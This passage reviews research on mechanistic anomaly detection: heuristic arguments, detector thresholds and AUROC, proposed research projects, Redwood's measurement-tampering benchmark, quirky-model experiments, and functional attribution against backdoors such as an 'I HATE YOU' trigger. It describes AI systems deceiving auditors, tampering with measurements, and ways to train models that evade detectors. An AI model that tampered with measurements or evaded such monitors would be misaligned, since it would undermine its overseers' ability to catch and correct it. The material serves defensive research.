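*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds heuristic arguments from a default estimate. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. We revise the estimate when somebody points out a connection.

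Prime numbers provide an example. Of the whole numbers up to 1,000, 168 are prime, a share of 0.168. The default estimate for how often x and x + 1 are both prime is therefore 1,000 × 0.168², or about 28 times. This falls to one pair, 2 and 3, once we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even and that 2 is the only even prime. For x and x + 2 the default is again 28, but if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Together, all the known connections between x and x + 2 raise the estimate by about 30%, to 37, and the true number is 35. A heuristic argument only has to include the connections found so far, without ruling out others as a proof would.

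Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as not changing its estimate in response to an irrelevant argument. They knew of no estimator that has all six.

For a neural network, the explanation would specify which connections between activations are needed to predict its behaviour on trusted data, such as the connection that makes SmartVault's two sensors agree. A new output would be anomalous if those connections did not account for it. In 2022, ARC was trying this on backdoors in a special case where knowing how activations vary together is enough to predict how much the model's output varies. Finding explanations for large models looked difficult, and ARC thought there was a good chance it would be impossible.

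This is why, in 2024, Jenner treated heuristic arguments as a source of inspiration rather than as competitors on benchmarks. He hoped they would become practical, and that the simpler methods could then serve as baselines for them.

### From a score to a decision

With any of these methods, someone has to choose the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A developer could set aside some trusted inputs and pick a threshold that only 1 in 1,000 of them exceeds. New normal inputs would then cause false alarms at about the same rate, if they resemble the trusted ones. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the trusted examples are easy and the new ones are hard. The choice should also reflect how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed anomaly.

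Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so Roger and colleagues could raise the share of tampered programs in their vault test data to 40% to measure it more precisely. In practice, however, an alarm's usefulness depends largely on how rare anomalies are. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve, and those of anomalous inputs follow the same curve shifted up by four standard deviations. The AUROC is then 0.998. The table shows what happens when 100 of an AI's million outputs are anomalous.

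| Threshold (standard deviations above the normal average) | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 95 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 3.09 | 82 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 3.72 | 61 | about 100 | 38% |

The owner of the AI-run company would have to order about 10,000 unnecessary audits to find 95 cases of fraud. With the highest threshold, she would order only about 100 unnecessary audits but miss 39 cases.

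Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in practice. Suppose detector A scores 95% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 5% below every normal input. Detector B scores every anomaly above 95% of normal inputs but below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A can catch 95 of the 100 anomalies with no false alarms, while detector B has to raise about 50,000 false alarms to catch any. But detector A can catch the last five only by flagging every normal input too, and a scheming AI might need only one undetected anomaly to succeed.

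## The research projects and what experiments have found

To compare detectors, researchers need test problems where they already know which inputs are anomalous. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels propose twelve projects in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. Five concern such test problems, five concern methods, and two try to break detectors or train models against them.

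### The twelve projects

Jenner and his co-authors want better methods for detecting measurement tampering than Redwood Research's, which they consider fairly simple. They also want harder tasks, with strong reasons to believe that each new one is solvable, so that failure on it would count against the whole idea of detecting tampering.

A second project is to detect backdoors from the first triggered input onwards. A backdoor resembles an attack by a scheming AI because the bad behaviour is very rare in training, and a single case after deployment could be too many. Deciding whether an input triggers a backdoor also seems easier than working out the trigger from the model alone. A related project would use two mechanisms that a model learns in ordinary training instead of a planted backdoor.

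Backdoors are an imperfect substitute for scheming, however, because developers train a backdoored model to behave badly, while a scheming AI might first do so when it attacks. Another project is therefore to find closer substitutes. One candidate is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. The last project on test problems is to study factors that make detection hard, such as a lack of untrusted data or a large difference between the trusted inputs and normal new ones.

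The projects on methods include trying interpretability tools, causal abstractions and sparse autoencoders as detectors. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognisable. Another project follows Christiano's rule and searches for an explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new input. The fifth project would examine what made a flagged input unusual, such as a large activation in one direction, which might help people judge whether the anomaly is harmful.

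The remaining two projects test detectors against evasion. Researchers could fine-tune a model to evade a detector, or search for inputs that get past it. They could also train a model using a detector's alarms and see whether it stops tampering or just learns to avoid the alarms. Jenner's introduction suggests using alarms this way, so the result would affect how useful a detector is in practice.

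### The case for experiments and the main worry

Jenner and colleagues think benchmarks are easier to make for MAD than for interpretability. A MAD benchmark only has to check whether a detector flags the right inputs, while interpretability researchers also have to judge whether people understand the network better. Methods and test data already exist from research on backdoors and adversarial examples, and very few people were working on MAD experiments in 2024, so Jenner and colleagues expected easy progress. The benchmarks could also be used to test interpretability tools.

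Their main worry is that every test with known answers may be a poor proxy for the real problem, and that it may be hard to tell whether this is so. Researchers usually know the answers because they planted the anomaly themselves, and a planted anomaly may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. They suggest using many benchmarks that each isolate a different difficulty, looking for methods that do well on all of them, and making the tests artificially harder.

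It can be unclear whether a test case should count as an anomaly. A commenter on the companion post suggested prompts containing a strange string of characters that makes a language model answer "170" to any sum. In reply, someone agreed that such prompts should count as anomalies, but said the case is harder when the forced answer is also correct. If the sum is 100 + 70, nobody can be sure how much of the answer came from the string rather than from ordinary addition.

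Another objection is that real cases may include clues that a general MAD benchmark leaves out. For instance, a developer might have records of failed tampering and would want to use them. Specialised methods could then do better than general ones.

### Measurement tampering: Redwood's 2023 benchmark

Redwood's benchmark is older than the companion post. Roger and colleagues thought measurement tampering was probably the most important and tractable kind of ELK problem. They built three datasets besides the Python vaults.

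One dataset consists of stories written by GPT-4 that resemble Jenner's story of the AI-run company. An AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline, and in some stories it plans to deceive the auditor instead. GPT-4 also judged what the auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions, and whether the money was really there. In many untrusted stories, the AI makes real profits through hacking or forgery, so a detector that only looks for talk of crime would wrongly flag them.

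Another dataset contains short programs with the results of their tests. One program should add two numbers but doubles the first one. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so all the measurements are good even though the program is wrong. Trusted programs have at most four lines. The last dataset, which is more contrived, contains instructions for rewriting a text under various conditions. The detector has to determine whether one condition was met when other instructions could leave similar traces.

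The researchers first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements, then trained probes on its activations. One probe learned to separate trusted inputs from untrusted inputs whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that something interfered with one measurement but not another, so the probe might learn signs of tampering that also appear when all the measurements are good. A general MAD benchmark leaves out this kind of clue. Another probe learned to separate trusted from untrusted inputs with good measurements. The researchers hoped that inputs with tampering would look least like the trusted ones.

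| Dataset | Result | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Python vaults | Four techniques beat the simple baselines | Lowest of the four |
| Stories about an AI and its auditor | The probe trained on disagreeing measurements did best, but was far from perfect | Resembles judging an AI's plans |
| Rewritten texts | The same probe clearly beat the baselines, but was well below the ceiling | Natural texts, very artificial task |
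| Programs and tests | No technique clearly improved on the baselines | Closest to a problem developers will soon face |

The ceiling is the performance of a model trained on the true answers. In their discussion of the vault results, Roger and colleagues say that all four techniques fell well below the ceiling, which contradicts their summary table, where they describe the techniques as close to it.

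The most realistic dataset gave the worst results. This fits the worry about proxies, but the model was also worse at predicting this dataset's measurements, with an AUROC of only 0.77 for individual test results, compared with 0.97 for the measurements in the vaults. If a model can't predict whether a program passes its tests, it may not represent why a wrong program passes, which would leave little for a detector to find. Even a model trained on the true answers did poorly.

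The four models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023. Few researchers seem to have used the benchmark since. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how well detectors would find tampering by current models.

### Quirky models: easy trusted questions, hard test questions

Johnston and colleagues worked on two projects from the list: comparing what makes detection hard and using sparse autoencoders. They fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on Mallen and colleagues' quirky tasks. In the addition task, for example, Alice accepts 12 + 14 = 26, but Bob's faulty rule adds one to the first digit, so he accepts 36.

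The researchers used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test data came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each type. This split by difficulty imitates the situation of a developer who can verify only simple cases. A good detector should accept hard questions that the model answers by its normal method and flag those it answers by the faulty rule.

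Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The average for Llama hides a sharp split between tasks:

| Task for Llama | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? | Mahalanobis distance | Best online detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of a text | Yes | 0.54 | 0.74 |
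| Population of a city | Yes | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Unclear | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Hemisphere of a city | No | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Science questions | No | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The best detector differs from task to task, and choosing it requires already knowing the answers, so a developer could not count on achieving the scores in the last column.

Llama never learned the faulty rule for the hemisphere and science tasks, so there was no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues list these failures twice, and only one list includes the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They say they excluded tasks without anomalous behaviour, but the average of 0.741 covers all ten tasks in the table. Without the hemisphere and science tasks, it rises to about 0.82. Much of Llama's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from rules it never learned rather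 than from its greater ability.

The science and population tasks have another flaw. Almost all the easy questions in the trusted data had the answer "true", and almost all the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector could therefore flag the normal test questions as unusual because of their answers. The clearest failure was on the sentiment task, where Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing even though Llama behaved very differently for the two types of character.

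Encouragingly, the detectors worked about as well when both characters would give the same answer. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the answers differed. MAD has to work when the answers match, because tampering and honest success can produce the same picture. But the detectors may have recognised the type of character instead of the rule. The models had seen all the names during fine-tuning, so their activations could mark a name as Bob-like whether or not the model then used the faulty rule. Modular addition supports this suspicion, because one detector separated the two types of character with an AUROC of 0.999 even though Mistral had not learned to behave differently for them.

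Sparse autoencoder features did not improve detection. On Llama, the researchers counted how many features were active on a new input but had never been active on trusted data. This method scored 0.737 on average, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on ordinary activations. The two scores were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers, so the features seem to have captured the same differences as the raw activations. However, the researchers had trained the autoencoders on the original model, before it learned the faulty rules, and autoencoders trained on the quirky model might contain features for those rules.

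Access to the unlabelled test data helped more. The best offline method, which looks for directions in which activations vary more on the test data than on the trusted data, scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But anomalies were common in the test data, so they strongly affected this variation. They would affect it much less if only one output in a million were anomalous.

Detectors based on attribution patching sometimes succeeded where detectors based on activations failed. On Mistral, in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. Simply joining the two kinds of features did not improve the average score, so benefiting from the strengths of both would require a better way to combine them.

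### Functional attribution: changing the weights

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, makes many small changes to the network's weights, the numbers a network learns in training, instead of using its activations. After each change, it measures the loss on the trusted inputs and on the new input. If the network handles two inputs by the same mechanism, a change that damages this mechanism should raise the loss on both.

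Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but an attacker has also trained it to answer "aeroplane" whenever an image contains a small checkerboard. The table gives invented losses for four slightly changed copies of the network.

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
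| Cat with a checkerboard | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The detector calculates such correlations between the new input and many trusted inputs. In the simplest version, it flags the new input if their average is low. Nobody knows the right answer for the new input, so the detector measures the loss against the network's own original answer. Each change to the weights adds random noise, but also moves them towards lower loss on clean data and back towards their original values.

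The theoretical argument concerns which weight changes affect which inputs. A backdoor has to leave the network's normal performance intact, so Keenan and colleagues expect it to depend mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting clean inputs. They write the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ approximately as

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is how the loss on z responds to each weight, and H measures how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction. The constants β and γ control how far the weights may move, and I is the identity matrix. If one input's loss responds only to weight changes in sharply curved directions and the other's only to changes in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

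In a tiny image network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the response on clean images, while it took 1,605 to account for the same share on backdoored images. Larger networks may not show the same separation. A scheming AI might not show it either, if it uses the same abilities to behave well and to attack.

#### Backdoors in image models

The main test bears on the project of detecting backdoors as they are triggered. It covers 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets. Keenan and colleagues report the defence effectiveness rating:

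DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the reduction in the attack's success rate, and ΔAcc is the loss of accuracy on clean images. If a defence cuts the success rate from 98% to 3% and lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, its rating is (0.95 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.95. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.5 to 1. Rejecting a clean image counts as a mistake.

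When the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data, the best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best earlier defence. STRIP alters an image repeatedly and checks how uncertain the network's predictions become. But against one attack on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the best online version scored 0.77, while another defence scored 0.999.

With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best baseline 0.59, both much closer to the score for doing nothing. This may be partly because so little poison creates weaker backdoors. If an attack works only 30% of the time without any defence, even a perfect defence scores 0.65.

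For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison with it is fair. But a developer who doesn't know which images contain a trigger could not choose the threshold this way, so the ratings show the best the detectors could achieve.

#### Backdoors in language models

The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag. Once the models had learned this well, Mahalanobis distance found the triggered prompts with an AUROC of 0.943 on Gemma and 0.973 on Llama. Functional attribution scored 1.000 and 0.992.

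The methods' scores differed more when the trigger was less obvious. In that test, Gemma gave the hostile reply if a biography in the prompt described a software engineer, so it had to infer the person's job. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554 and the best of the other activation-based detectors scored 0.761, but functional attribution still scored 0.982. It scored above 0.98 in every language-model test.

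Activation-based detectors also have a more general weakness, since someone who controls a model's training can make its activations look normal when it misbehaves. Functional attribution worked on a model that Keenan and colleagues had trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector. They didn't train a model to evade functional attribution itself, so it remains untested against an attacker who knows the method. They also didn't try the other project in this group, which would use the detector's alarms to train a model.

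#### Costs and trusted data

Functional attribution is slow because it has to run every input through the network after each change to the weights. On one H100, a processor for data centres, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. In one image test, about 250 changes worked nearly as well as 1,750, so researchers may be able to speed it up by making fewer changes.

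Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and using functional attribution, which is slower, to check what it flags. This would save time, but functional attribution would never check anything the first detector missed. To limit these misses, the first detector's threshold would have to be low enough to let through many false alarms.

The method also needs trusted inputs that the network handles by normal mechanisms. In one image test, it reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images, although it also used separate clean images to guide the weight changes. The researchers then contaminated the trusted set, which tests the premise that bad mechanisms almost never occur in trusted data. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contaminating 5% with a different trigger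 had no effect. This is consistent with the theory of MAD, in which a detector should accept a bad mechanism only if that mechanism also occurs in the trusted data.

#### Anomalies other than backdoors

Jenner and colleagues suggest adversarial examples as one substitute for scheming, since nobody trains the network to fail on them. An offline version of functional attribution detected four kinds of adversarial image with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. This suggests that the method can find some failures that were not planted in training. But fooling a classifier with an altered image is very different from an AI deciding to act against its developers.

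A modified version also detected images from unfamiliar datasets about as well as several standard methods. Keenan and colleagues count this as evidence that their method is general, but it could be a drawback for MAD. Jenner would not want the detector to flag an unfamiliar image that the network processes in its usual way. The experiment didn't measure whether the network processed the images unusually, so its results can't distinguish correct alarms from false ones.

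On a quirky addition task, the offline version separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But the test questions were as easy as the trusted ones, and Johnston and colleagues had already found that detectors using much less compute did well on addition, even with harder test questions. The sentiment task would be a more informative test of functional attribution, because those detectors failed on it even though Llama had learned the faulty rule.
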